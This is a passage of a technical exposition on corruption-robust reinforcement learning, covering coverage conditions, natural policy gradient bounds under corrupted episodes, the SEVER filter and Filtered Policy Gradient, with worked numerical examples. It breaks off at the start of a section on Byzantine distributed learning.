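Spreading the data evenly across states and actions gives only limited protection against corruption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that with S states and A actions, some state-action pair must have at most 1/(SA) of the data. With 50 states and 4 actions, that is 0.5%, so an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.5% of the data can fabricate everything the learner knows about that pair. They attribute this weakness to the number of separate quantities the learner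 must estimate from one pool of data, since the adversary can concentrate on one of them. A learner that can still act can partly defend itself by trying the neglected action more often.

### Uniform and single-policy coverage

*Uniform coverage* requires enough data in every feature direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν must be at least some ξ > 0, so wᵀΣ_ν w is at least ξ for every unit vector w. With one-hot features, ξ is the probability of the rarest pair. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. If ε is larger than ξ, an adversary can corrupt all the data along the weakest direction, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee under this condition becomes vacuous.

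*Single-policy coverage* requires the data to represent only one good policy. It uses the same ratio as κ but replaces the random actions in d* with the policy's own. With one-hot features, this is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to that pair's share of the data. A learner can aim to match a policy that the data cover well, even if it is not the best one.

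Uniform coverage is the strongest of the three conditions. It implies that κ is at most 1/ξ, because wᵀΣ_{d*} w is at most 1 for any unit vector w. A finite κ implies single-policy coverage of the best policy, with a ratio of at most |A|κ. Neither converse holds. If the chain had a side room that the best policy never enters, κ could be finite without any data from that room, but uniform coverage would fail. A dataset of the best policy's runs covers that policy perfectly, but κ is not finite because the data contain no examples of the agent going back.

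The table applies the three measures to the chain with n = 7.

| Distribution ν | κ | Single-policy ratio | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, random action | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| All 16 pairs equally | 3.8 | 7.7 | 0.063 |
| State 7 half the time, other states equally, random actions | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.036 |
| Best policy's states, random actions | 1 | 2 | 0.027 |
| Best policy's states and actions | infinite | 1 | 0 |

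The ordering concerns only whether each condition holds, not the values of ξ and κ. For example, changing the starting distribution from equal weight on all state-action pairs to the states the best policy visits lowers ξ by more than half but improves κ from 3.8 to 1.

A further condition requires the data to cover every policy. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) measures this coverage at a given step of the episode by comparing how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio over all policies and pairs. If this ratio is finite at each step, so is κ, because one of those policies follows the best policy up to that step and then acts at random. The condition can hold without uniform coverage, because the data may omit pairs that no policy can reach.

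### Who has such a starting distribution

Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any closed and bounded set of feature vectors, some ν has κ at most d and uses no more than d² pairs. It can be found by fitting the smallest ellipsoid around the feature vectors, without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the best policy. To use it, however, the learner must be able to put the environment into the state in each of those pairs.

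A simulator may allow this, depending on its interface. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of access beyond ordinary episodes:

- A generative model, or global simulator, can produce a next state and reward for any pair on request, so any ν is available.
- Resets from an exploratory distribution are what the guarantees for NPG assume.
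- A local simulator can return to states that the learner has already visited, but the learner must reach them first.

Local access is weaker than a ready-made ν, but it can help a lot. On the chain with n = 20, a learner that saves the furthest state it has reached and restarts from it needs an average of two attempts per link, or about 40 in total. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) gives Go-Explore as a practical example. That algorithm achieved record results on several Atari games where rewards are hard to find by restarting from saved states. Even so, *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that almost all research on algorithms ignores the extra access that simulators provide.

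Demonstrations can supply the starting states. If a competent driver's log records the situations a good policy meets, a trainer with a driving simulator can restart it in those situations and try random actions. The resulting distribution is close to the one with κ = 1 in the table. Without a simulator, the trainer has only the driver's own choices, which provide single-policy coverage at best. The log also has to be clean, because the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for NPG takes ν as given and does not apply if an adversary has removed the decisive states from the log before training starts.

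Outside a simulator, the assumption is often unrealistic. A hospital cannot put a patient into a chosen state of illness to test a treatment, and a company cannot rerun last month's conversation with a customer. The learner may instead have an exploration policy that reaches the important states from the ordinary starting distribution. If it can't reset to chosen states and has no such policy, it has to build coverage by exploring, as *PC-PG* (2020) does. Zhang and colleagues list their method's dependence on ν as an open problem.

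A learner that has a ν usually cannot tell how good ν is, because the exact value of κ depends on which states the best policy visits, and the learner is still looking for that policy. Bounds such as κ ≤ d and κ ≤ 1/ξ don't require knowing the best policy, but they can be far too pessimistic. For equal pairs on the short chain, 1/ξ is 16 and the true κ is 3.8.

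## Why natural policy gradient tolerates bounded corruption

At the fork, one false return could reverse an update only because there was no limit on its size. Zhang and colleagues show more generally (Theorem 4.1) that if false rewards stay between 0 and 1, NPG with no defence against corruption finds a policy whose gap is at most of order √ε.

The theorem has three premises:

- For every policy, Q is linear in the features, with a vector of length at most W.
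- Training episodes can start from a distribution ν with finite κ, so ν covers the states that the best policy visits.
- A strong adversary corrupts at most a share ε of all episodes. It may report any next state in those episodes, but every false reward lies between 0 and 1.

For any target α above 0, there are then settings of NPG that do not involve ε and that keep the expected gap below the order of

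max( α, W√(|A|κε/(1 − γ)³) ).

"The order of" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The gap is for a policy picked at random from all those the learner played. Picking the best one instead would require reliable test episodes, but the adversary could corrupt those too.

More data can make α arbitrarily small but does not reduce the other term, which doubles when ε rises from 1% to 4%.

### From regression errors to lost return

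The proof first separates the loss from having made too few updates from the loss due to wrong fitted values. This step is the NPG regret lemma of Agarwal and colleagues, who based it on a 2009 analysis by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour. Let e(t) be the regression error of update t, meaning the mean squared difference between fitted and true action values over clean data from that update's policy. After T updates the average gap is in expectation at most

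(W/(1 − γ)) √(2 log|A|/T) + (1/T) Σ √(4|A|κ e(t)/(1 − γ)³),

with the sum running over all updates.

The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's action probabilities to the best policy's, averaged over the states the best policy visits. Where the best policy always takes one action, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the learner's probability of taking that action.

At the fork, the coin-flipping policy gives the best action a probability of 0.5, so the divergence there is log 2, or 0.69. One update raises the probability to 0.63 and lowers the divergence to 0.46. The best policy spends 53% of its discounted time at the fork, so the average divergence falls by 0.53 × 0.23, or about 0.12.

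The size of this fall depends on the gap. With perfect fitted values and a very small step size η, one update lowers the average divergence by η(1 − γ) times the current gap. At the fork, with η = 1, this would be 0.1 × 1.42, or 0.14. The actual fall is slightly smaller because the step is not small. In general,

fall in divergence ≥ η(1 − γ) × gap − η × err(t) − η²W²/2,

where err(t) measures how far the fitted values misjudge the best policy's advantage over the current one.

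If the learner starts with equal probabilities, the divergence starts at no more than log|A|. It can never drop below 0, so it can fall by at most log|A| in total. With accurate fitted values, the gap therefore cannot stay large for many updates. Summing the inequality over T updates, dividing by ηT(1 − γ) and choosing η = √(2 log|A|/(W²T)) gives the first term of the bound.

This argument assumes only that the fitted vector has length at most W. The inequality would still hold if an adversary chose the vector within that limit, and err(t) would account for all the damage.

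The mean squared error at the best policy's states can exceed e(t) by the factor |A|κ/(1 − γ) from the discussion of coverage. Taking the root, and counting it once for the best policy's action and once for the learner's, gives

err(t) ≤ 2√(|A|κ e(t)/(1 − γ)),

and dividing by 1 − γ produces the second term. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a typical regression error of 0.01, which means e(t) = 0.0001, allows a gap of up to 0.89.

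Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for any comparison policy, not just the best one. They also allow action values to be only roughly linear, which adds a term of √(4|A|b)/(1 − γ). Here b is the mean squared error of a fit to unlimited clean data, measured at the comparison policy's states with random actions. With b = 0.01 and the same two actions, this term is 2.8. Zhang and colleagues assume exact linearity, so b is 0.

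### How far false episodes can move the fit

The next step is to bound e(t) when a share ε(t) of the episodes in update t is corrupted. This requires a limit on false returns. With false rewards of at most 1, a false return cannot exceed the length of its run. The learner's own random draw ends the run, so the adversary cannot prolong it. The chance that a run lasts more than h steps is γʰ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all M runs in an update are shorter than

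H = log(M/δ)/log(1/γ).

H is 131 for 10,000 episodes with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, although the average run has 10 steps. The proof uses the longest run because the adversary may corrupt that one.

Linear regression minimises the average of (y − w·x)², where x is the feature vector of a data point and y its return. One data point contributes 2(w·x − y)x to the gradient of this average. Since x has length at most 1, w has length at most W and y is at most H, the contribution has length at most 2(W + H). Replacing one point with another changes the sum by at most twice that. If the adversary replaces a share ε(t) of the points, the average gradient moves by at most

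4(W + H)ε(t).

An unlimited y would remove this cap, and a single episode could then move the gradient by any amount.

The learner's vector w is the best fit to the corrupted data, so moving from w towards the true vector w* cannot reduce the corrupted loss. The clean loss may still fall in that direction, but only at a rate of 4(W + H)ε(t) or less per unit of distance, apart from sampling error. For squared error, the excess loss at w is exactly half this rate times the distance to w*. Two vectors of length at most W are at most 2W apart, which gives

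e(t) ≤ 4(W² + WH) × (ε(t) + √((8/M) log(4d/δ))).

This is Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 4.2. They cite a general result on convex losses from *Sever* (2018), a paper on optimisation with corrupted data, for the step from a small gradient to a small loss. The square root in the bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as M grows, but the term in ε(t) does not depend on M.

None of this requires the learner to recognise a false episode. The number of features d appears only inside a logarithm, because the argument uses the lengths of vectors and not their coordinates.

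The proof also applies the cap H to clean returns, including those the adversary erases. This is correct if clean rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the paper's general assumption limits only their mean and variance. In the earlier example, the reward is 10 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can replace every 10 with a 0, which is a permitted value, and make the action look worthless. This lowers the average reward by 0.1, whereas the same share of corruption could shift it by at most 0.01 if clean rewards also stayed between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore safest to read as a result for problems in which clean rewards are bounded too.

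### Why concentrating the attack does not help

The adversary can divide its total training budget among the updates as it likes. It might leave most updates alone and corrupt a few completely. Since every update uses M episodes, the shares ε(t) must average at most ε over the T updates.

Substituting the bound on e(t) into the regret lemma gives a loss proportional to the average of √ε(t). The square root is a concave function, so this average is largest when all the shares are equal, and it never exceeds √ε. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and T is 100:

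| How the adversary spends its budget | Average of √ε(t) |
|---|---|
| 1% of every update | 0.10 |
| 25% of four updates | 0.02 |
| All of one update | 0.01 |

An adversary who corrupts one entire update does little damage because the step size η is small. With two actions and T = 100, η times W is 0.12, so even if the adversary chooses the fitted vector, the update can change the ratio of the two actions' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(0.24), or 1.27. The other 99 updates use clean data and can correct this.

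However the adversary divides its budget, the gap is at most on the order of √ε. Because the argument compares upper bounds, it does not prove that an even attack is the most damaging one in any given environment. The learner does not need to identify which updates the adversary has attacked.

### The settings and the amount of data

Zhang and colleagues give explicit formulas for the number of updates and the number of episodes in each:

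- T = 2W² log|A| / (α²(1 − γ)²)
- M = 512|A|²κ²W²(W + H)² log(4d/δ) / (α⁴(1 − γ)⁶)

They set δ to α²(1 − γ)³/(32W²|A|κ). The total number of episodes is

TM = 1024|A|² log|A| κ²W⁴(W + H)² log(4d/δ) / (α⁶(1 − γ)⁸),

and the expected gap is then at most

3α + √(16|A|κ(W² + HW)ε/(1 − γ)³).

(The shorter form in the theorem leaves out HW. Apart from logarithms this changes nothing if W is at least of order 1/(1 − γ), as it must be when some action value is that large.)

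Halving α requires 4 times as many updates and 16 times as many episodes per update, so 64 times as many episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by 10⁸. If the action values also grow tenfold, W and H grow with them, which multiplies the total by about another million.

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for clean data also has M growing as α⁻⁴ and requires the power α⁻⁶, so corruption is not the reason for that power. They note that a sharper analysis of least squares would reduce the growth of M to α⁻² under further conditions, for example if ν covers every feature direction.

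None of the formulas contains ε, because NPG has no defence against corruption to tune.

However, M depends on κ. The learner needs no estimate of the corruption, but it does need an upper bound on κ, which it usually has to guess. A wrong guess does limited harm, because the part of the gap that comes from too little data grows with the square root of the ratio of the true κ to the guess. A guess that is four times too low doubles that part. A higher guess is safer but requires more episodes, and their number grows with the square of the guess. If the learner uses the distribution that guarantees κ ≤ d and there are 100 features, the safe guess is 100, and M is 10,000 times as large as for κ = 1.

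### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose γ is 0.9. Rewards are at most 1, so no expected return can exceed 10. If Q reaches 10 for some policy, W must be at least 10, because feature vectors have length at most 1. This example uses W = 10, two actions, the ideal κ = 1 and a corruption level of 1%.

Even without the HW term and the 3α, the bound on the gap is

√(16 × 2 × 100 × 0.01/0.001) = √32,000, or about 179.

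This is 18 times the largest possible return. Even a policy that earns nothing has a gap of at most 10, so the bound does not rule out any policy.

Including HW weakens the bound further. For a target of α = 1 and two features, the formulas give 13,863 updates with about 10¹⁸ episodes each. H is then 543 and the corruption term is about 1,330. That term falls below 10 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 1.8 million, compared with one in 32,000 without HW. Even with the hidden constant in the theorem's short form set to 1, the bound is too large, at 45.

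The real damage can be far smaller, as a simple attack illustrates (this example is not a published result). The environment has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.50 and 0.45 per step. Every training episode starts with a random action, so κ is 1. The best policy has a return of 5, and always choosing the worse action gives a return of 4.5.

The adversary corrupts 1% of all episodes, always ones that measure the worse action, and reports a reward of 1 at every step, so the false returns average 10. At first the policy chooses both actions equally often, so the false episodes are 2% of the data on the worse action. They raise its fitted value from 4.73 to 4.83, above the better action's 4.78. The policy therefore shifts towards the worse action and collects more uncorrupted data on it. This reduces the false episodes' share of that data, but not enough to reverse the ranking. When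 the policy always takes the worse action, its fitted value is about 4.56, against 4.55 for the better one. With enough updates the learner settles on the worse action and loses 0.5.

A loss of 0.5 is 5% of the largest possible return. It is ten times the lower bound of 0.05 for learners that commit to one action, but only about 0.3% of 179. A more effective attack might cause a larger loss, and the example doesn't show how much larger.

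Under the theorem's premises, the largest possible damage shrinks to zero as ε does, at least as fast as √ε, even if the adversary sees everything and falsifies transitions as well as rewards. The theorem does not guarantee how well a particular system trained with 1% false data will perform, so an engineer who wants a number would have to test the system under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRPO's resistance to small attacks on the humanoid task agrees with the theorem, but that task satisfies neither the linearity assumption nor the assumption about ν.

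If W and κ are fixed, the corruption term in the theorem also does not grow with the number of features, apart from logarithms. Zhang and colleagues stress this property because robust statistics has long sought estimators whose error does not grow with dimension. However, the property depends on W and κ staying small, and either may grow with the problem. For comparison, Maity and Mitra leave both corrupted transitions and function approximation to future work.

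### Large tables

In tabular problems, W grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With S = 50 states, 4 actions and every action value equal to 10, W is about 141. The theorem's bound is proportional to W, so it increases with the size of the table even if κ stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues remove this dependence in a corollary, which bounds the gap by the order of

max( α, √(|A|κε/(1 − γ)⁵) ).

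The improvement comes from analysing the regression more closely. Their proof assumes that the learner starts from a table of zeros, processes the data points one at a time, and then averages all the tables it produced along the way. Each data point changes only the entry for its own state and action, moving it part of the way towards the observed return. Returns lie between 0 and H, so every entry stays in that range. The limit on the length of w can only shrink the entries, so it keeps them there too.

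The squared error on a false data point is therefore at most H², whatever the size of the table, whereas the general proof had to allow for predictions as large as W. A constant times H²ε(t) now replaces 4(W² + WH)ε(t) in the bound on e(t). Because H is 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm, H² accounts for the two extra powers of 1 − γ in the corollary. The argument fails for general linear features because a false data point for one pair also changes the predictions for other pairs and may push them outside the range.

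The sampling error still depends on W, so a larger table requires more episodes. κ can also depend on the number of states. If ν is uniform over all pairs and the best policy spends nearly all its time in one state, κ is close to S. The corollary is independent of the number of states only if ν favours the states that the best policy visits often.

In the tabular case, √ε may not be the true rate either. A rough calculation, again not a published result, suggests that the gap is at most proportional to ε when the clean rewards are also bounded and there are enough data. If the adversary corrupts a share c of the data on one state-action pair, it moves that pair's average by at most about cH. Weighting each pair's error by its share of the data and summing gives at most a small multiple of Hε. With one-hot features, the average error at the best policy's states can exceed this by a factor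 of |A|κ/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ once more bounds the gap at order |A|κHε/(1 − γ)².

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than the corollary's bound whenever |A|κε is below 1 − γ. The published proof has a square root because it uses squared errors. If the fitted values are wrong by H on a share ε of the data and correct elsewhere, the average error is Hε, but the root mean squared error is H√ε. For general features, κ compares only mean squares, so the shortcut does not work.

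## Filtering the data when corruption is unbounded

The √ε guarantee for plain NPG depends on the cap H on false returns. Without that cap, an adversary can choose the fitted vector w with only one false episode per update. Suppose it reports a very large return y for an episode with feature vector x. The squared error (y − w·x)² contains the term −2y(w·x), which outweighs the other episodes' contributions when y is large enough. Minimising the loss then makes w·x as large as possible, so w ends up close to W times the unit vector in the direction of x.

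At the fork, the adversary could report a return of a billion for one episode of action 2 in every update. The fitted values would then be nearly W for action 2 and nearly 0 for action 1, so the learner would settle on action 2, with a gap of 2.84. With 10,000 episodes per update, this attack needs a corruption level of only 0.01%.

If clean rewards always lie between 0 and 1, the learner can easily defend itself by clipping every reward to that range. This leaves clean rewards unchanged, and the √ε guarantee applies again. Clipping is harder to justify in the setting of Zhang and colleagues, who limit only the mean and variance of clean rewards, so some clean rewards can be very large. If an action is worth taking because it occasionally yields a very large reward, clipping reduces the rewards that make it worthwhile.

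Deleting the episodes that fit worst can fail because false episodes pull the fit towards themselves and may end up fitting better than the clean ones. Deleting the episodes with the longest gradients fails when there are many features. With 500 features and a spread of 1 in every direction, a typical clean gradient has a length of about √500, or 22. An adversary can give its false gradients the same length and point them all the same way. If they make up 10% of the data, they move the average gradient by 2.2 without having unusual lengths. However, they raise the variance along their shared direction to about 45 times what it should be.

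### The SEVER filter

*Sever* introduced a filter of the same name, written SEVER here, that looks for this excess variance. For linear regression it works as follows.

1. **Fit.** Run ordinary regression on the remaining episodes to get w.
2. **Centre the gradients.** Compute each episode's gradient, 2(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, and subtract the average gradient.
3. **Find the direction of greatest spread.** This is the unit vector v along which the centred gradients have the largest average squared length. It is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.
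4. **Score.** An episode's score is the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. **Check.** If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return w.
6. **Remove.** Otherwise draw a number T uniformly between 0 and the largest score, remove every episode that scores T or more, and return to step 1.

Step 6 removes each episode with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score. It always removes the top-scoring episode, so the procedure must end. The threshold is a multiple of the variance that clean gradients can have. If the filter has not removed too much data and the average score is above the threshold, false episodes account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes at least as many false episodes as clean ones in expectation.

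This limits how much data the filter removes. With ε = 0.01, it removes at most 11% of the episodes with probability at least 90%.

### One round on ten episodes

This example is illustrative, not a published result. A learner chooses between two actions and has five episodes of each. Before corruption, action 1's returns average 3 and action 2's average 2. The adversary changes one of action 1's returns from 3 to −27. With one-hot features and no cap on w, the fit gives each action's average return.

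| Action | Returns | Fitted value | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 3, −27 | −3 | 100, 144, 196, 144, 2,304 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The average gradient is already 0, so centring changes nothing. The average squared gradient is 288.8 along action 1 and 0.8 along action 2, so v points along action 1. The gradients of action 2 have no component in that direction, so they score 0.

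In the clean data, the average squared gradient was 0.8 in both directions. Suppose the threshold is four times that, or 3.2. Since 288.8 is above the threshold, the filter draws T at random between 0 and 2,304. With probability 91.5%, T is above 196 and the filter removes only the false episode. The next fit then gives 3 and 2, and the filter stops because the average score is 0.89, which is below the threshold.

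With probability 4.3%, however, T is at most 100 and the filter removes every episode of action 1. This risk comes from having so few episodes, because a false return of −27 pulls the average of five returns so far that the clean ones look unusual too. With 50 episodes of each action and one extremely large false return, each clean return of action 1 would have only about a 0.04% chance of removal.

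One round of filtering may not be enough. Suppose the adversary replaces two of the returns for action 1, so that the five returns are 2, 3, 4, −6 and −33. Their average is −6, so the false −6 matches it exactly and scores 0. After the filter removes −33, the average rises to 0.75 and −6 gets the highest score.

*Sever* reports the same effect in a spam classifier attacked with 3% false emails. In 6 of 48 attacks, two rounds of filtering left the error rate high, at up to 13.5%, because some false emails could be detected only after others were removed. After a third round, the error rate was at most 7.4% in all six.

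### What can pass the filter

An adversary that knows how the filter works will avoid extreme values. Let G² be the largest variance that clean gradients can have in any direction, and suppose the filter stops once the average score is at most 4G². If a share ε of the episodes has gradients at a distance L from the average, all in the same direction, they add about εL² to the average score. The filter can leave them all in the data only if εL² ≤ 4G², so L can be at most 2G/√ε. They then move the average gradient by εL, which is at most 2G√ε.

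With G = 1 and ε = 0.01, false gradients can be up to 20 away and shift the average by up to 0.2. False gradients farther away would trigger another round of removal, and closer ones would shift the average less.

The number of features does not appear in this limit. *Sever* describes the √ε rate as probably the best possible without stronger assumptions. Methods with a better rate existed in 2019, but they needed either strong assumptions about the clean data, such as a normal distribution, or much more computation.

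### Filtered Policy Gradient

Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is NPG with SEVER in place of ordinary regression. The policy update itself stays the same. Under the same assumptions about linear action values and the starting distribution, but with no limit on false rewards, Theorem 5.1 bounds the expected gap by the order of

max( α, √(|A|κ(W² + σW)/(1 − γ)⁴) × ε^(1/4) ).

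The power 1/4 comes from two square roots. False episodes that pass the filter can shift the average gradient by an amount of order √ε. The regression error e(t) is bounded by this shift times the distance between the fitted and true vectors. That distance is at most 2W, so e(t) is also of order √ε. With bounded rewards, both the shift and the error were of order ε. The regret lemma then takes the square root of e(t).

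The corruption term in FPG's bound scales with ε^(1/4), so halving it requires a corruption level 16 times lower, compared with 4 times lower for NPG under bounded corruption, where the term scales with √ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is 0.32 and √ε is 0.1. The constants are no better than before. With γ = 0.9, W = 10, σ = 1, two actions, κ = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about 470 at ε = 0.01. The largest possible expected return is 10, and the bound drops below it only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in about 480 million.

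FPG also needs more data than NPG when there are many features, because the number of episodes per update grows with d log d rather than log d. As with NPG, the corruption term does not depend directly on d.

The original guarantee for SEVER holds with probability 9/10 for each fit. This is too weak for a learner that makes thousands of fits, because hundreds of them could fail with unbounded error. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the average error, which the regret lemma requires.

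#### Could the rate be better?

*Sever* proves an excess loss of order ε, instead of √ε, for losses that curve upward in every direction. The linear regression loss does so under uniform coverage, and the excess loss is then at most proportional to the squared gradient shift divided by the smallest eigenvalue ξ. A regression error of order ε would give FPG a gap of order √ε. This is the same power of ε as for bounded corruption, but the constant would grow as coverage gets worse.

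This is a plausible route to a better theorem but not yet a proof. The analysis of FPG allows the filter to remove too much data with probability √ε. The error can then be as large as 4W², so these failures alone contribute a term of order √ε to the average error. A proof of the faster rate would have to show that such failures are rarer.

#### Updates with too much corruption

No filter can work if most of the data in an update are false. The bound on e(t) holds only when the corrupted share ε(t) is at most a constant c. Zhang and colleagues do not compute c, but one step of their proof requires ε(t) to be at most 1/16.

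Because ε(t) must average at most ε, at most a fraction ε/c of the updates can exceed the limit c. For example, an adversary with a total budget of 1% can exceed a limit of 1/16 in at most 16% of the updates. For the updates above the limit, the proof uses only the cap W, which keeps e(t) at or below 4W² whatever the adversary does. Because each update is small, these updates together add a loss proportional to ε/c.

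(The published calculation adds 4W²ε/c here and leaves out the conversion from regression error to lost return. With the conversion, the term is 4W√(|A|κ/(1 − γ)³) × ε/c. This is still proportional to ε, so for small ε it does not change the ε^(1/4) rate.)

### Whether FPG needs to know ε

Zhang and colleagues state that FPG's settings do not depend on ε. This is clearly true of the step size, the number of updates and the number of episodes per update. The filter's threshold is less clear. In their main description it is a constant times the variance of the clean gradients, but the proof in their Appendix D uses 4(α₁² + β₁)G², where, up to constants,

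- α₁ = √(d log d/M) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/M),
- β₁ = 1 + d log d/(log(1/τ) + Mε),

and τ is the permitted probability that the clean data are unusually irregular. (The subscripts distinguish α₁ from the target gap α.)

The proof therefore uses ε to set the threshold, but a small change seems to remove this dependence. A dataset with little corruption also satisfies the definition for any higher corruption level, so the learner can set the threshold as if ε were at least d log d/M. Then β₁ is at most 2 and α₁ is small when M is large, so a fixed multiple of G² works for every ε below the breakdown point. This adds an error of order √(d log d/M), which the bound already contains. With 100 features and 10,000 episodes, the assumed minimum ε is about 4.6%, so M has to be large for this to work well.

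The threshold also depends on G, which the learner has to know or overestimate. G depends on the variance of a clean return and on the distance between the fitted vector and the true one. The variance can be up to γ/(1 − γ)² + σ²/(1 − γ), because both the rewards and the length of the run are random. The distance is unknown but at most 2W. For γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and W = 10, the variance can be 100 (a standard deviation of 10) and the distance can be 20, so G can be 2 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 60.

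The threshold 4G² is then 14,400, if the unspecified constants are 1. With settings this cautious, the filter removes a return of a billion, but at ε = 0.01 it would let through false returns about 600 away from their fitted values, even though no expected return exceeds 10. Setting G too low is more dangerous, because the filter may then go on deleting clean episodes, and the proof no longer limits how many.

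### Corrupted Q-learning with unknown reward noise

The method of Maity and Mitra needs ε but not a bound on the mean or variance of the clean rewards. It belongs to another family of algorithms, Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values for the best policy and updates one entry at a time. In their model, described earlier, only rewards are corrupted, and which ones are corrupted is random.

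The learner stores every reward for each state-action pair and estimates the pair's mean reward with a trimmed mean. It divides the stored rewards in half, uses the first half to find cut-off points for extreme values, and averages the rewards in the second half that lie between those points. The cut-off points depend on ε, so the learner needs ε to determine how much to trim.

Trimmed means are accurate with high probability but can occasionally be far off, so a second safeguard replaces any estimate outside a plausible range with 0. If the learner knows bounds on the mean and variance of the rewards, it can calculate this range. Otherwise, Maity and Mitra let the range grow as tᵖ, where t is the number of steps so far and p is a positive whole number. Eventually the range is wider than any fixed bound on the rewards, so it no longer excludes good estimates.

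The range is zero, and the method treats all rewards as 0, until the learner has seen every state-action pair often enough, which can take a long time. With 50 states and 4 actions, equally frequent visits to each pair, a million steps and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives a waiting period of about 284,000 steps if the bounds are known and about 806,000 if they are unknown and p = 1.

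After enough data, the error in every action value is at most of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps the learner spends on its least-visited state-action pair. FPG's bound on the mean squared error is of order √ε, which allows a larger typical error of order ε^(1/4). The tighter bound requires stronger assumptions, namely a finite table, a positive λ, uncorrupted transitions and an adversary that cannot choose which steps to corrupt.

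Maity and Mitra's lower bound has the same dependence on ε, σ and γ but does not contain λ. In their construction, a coin flip decides whether each reward is corrupted, with the same probability for rare and common pairs, so the factor 1/λ may be an artifact of the proof. This reasoning does not cover an adversary that can choose its targets, because it could corrupt a rare pair's rewards by changing fewer samples.

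The two methods need different information because they identify outliers differently. FPG compares the spread of the data with the spread expected of clean data, so it needs a bound on the noise. The trimmed mean removes a set number of extreme values, so it needs a bound on ε.

### The neural-network version

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues built the filter into TRPO and called the result FPG-TRPO. TRPO finds its update with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations, so the filter scores each time step by how badly the step fits the solution. FPG-TRPO filters the data once per update, and also uses the filtered data to train the network that estimates state values and to set how far the policy may move.

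FPG-TRPO takes an upper bound on ε as a setting. In each of four rounds, it removes the highest-scoring time steps, which make up ε/2 of the data, so it removes 2ε in total. It uses no threshold or random draw. *Sever* recommends a similar simplification for practical use, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than the random version. But because of this simplification, the tested algorithm isn't level-agnostic and Theorem 5.1 does not cover it.

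With ε set to 0.01, this version removes 2% of the data even if they are all clean. In the earlier example, an action gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The rewards of 10 get the highest scores and make up only 1% of the data, so the filter removes them all and the action looks worthless. The version with a threshold would keep clean data like these if the threshold allows for their variance.

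Removing a fixed share of the data can also remove too little. In the experiments, the filter removes 500 of the 25,000 time steps in a batch. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, one corrupted episode supplies 4% of the batch, and even a perfect ranking would leave half of the corrupted steps in place. The corruption level may be 1% over the whole of training and still be much higher in the batches that contain corrupted episodes.

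Computing the direction of greatest spread is computationally demanding for large networks, because the matrix of gradients has one column for every parameter. With 25,000 time steps and 100,000 parameters, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues listed this as an open problem. They also asked whether similar filters would work with PPO and SAC, two other widely used algorithms, and what the best possible rate is between their upper bound of ε^(1/4) and their lower bound of ε.

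### The 2021 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FPG-TRPO on the same six MuJoCo tasks. They used the attack that had ruined TRPO, flipping and magnifying the rewards in 1% of episodes, and tuned the multiplier δ separately for each algorithm.

With or without the attack, FPG-TRPO learned about as well as TRPO did on clean data. Its Half-Cheetah learned to run forward even under the attack that made TRPO's run backward. These tasks have continuous actions and no special starting distribution, so the method worked where the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

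The humanoid task shows why the filter was effective. TRPO had coped only with mild attacks, but FPG-TRPO coped with every value of δ up to 64. The filter caught a larger share of the false data as δ increased. It missed more of them when δ was small, but attacks that mild did little harm even to TRPO. This agrees with the calculation above, in which false data can pass the filter only if they are small enough that their effect is limited.

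This attack is easy to filter at large δ because the corrupted rewards become obvious outliers. A better attack would make the corruption just small enough to escape the filter and point all the false gradients in one direction. It could also concentrate on rarely visited states, or corrupt transitions, which the theory permits but the experiment did not include. Tuning one multiplier does not test any of these attacks. The results therefore show that filtering stops an attack that makes ordinary TRPO fail, but they provide little evidence about how FPG-TRPO would perform against an adversary designed to defeat it.

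*Sever* tested its filter harder, although in supervised learning. It used false data designed to evade simple filters and tuned the attack against each defence, including SEVER. For the spam classifier, it tried 96 settings of the attack. With 1% false emails, SEVER's worst error rate was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% on clean data. The tuned attack still more than doubled the error, which an experiment with only conspicuous outliers could have missed.

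### Dishonest agents instead of false episodes

All the limits so far apply to an adversary that can place its false episodes anywhere. The problem becomes easier if the data come from several sources and only some of them are dishonest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, study m agents that explore copies of the same environment and report to a central server. A share α of the agents (unrelated to the target gap α) may work together and report anything in every episode. The server knows which agent sent each report, but not which agents are dishonest.

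Their method for combining reports, Weighted-Clique, works on averages:

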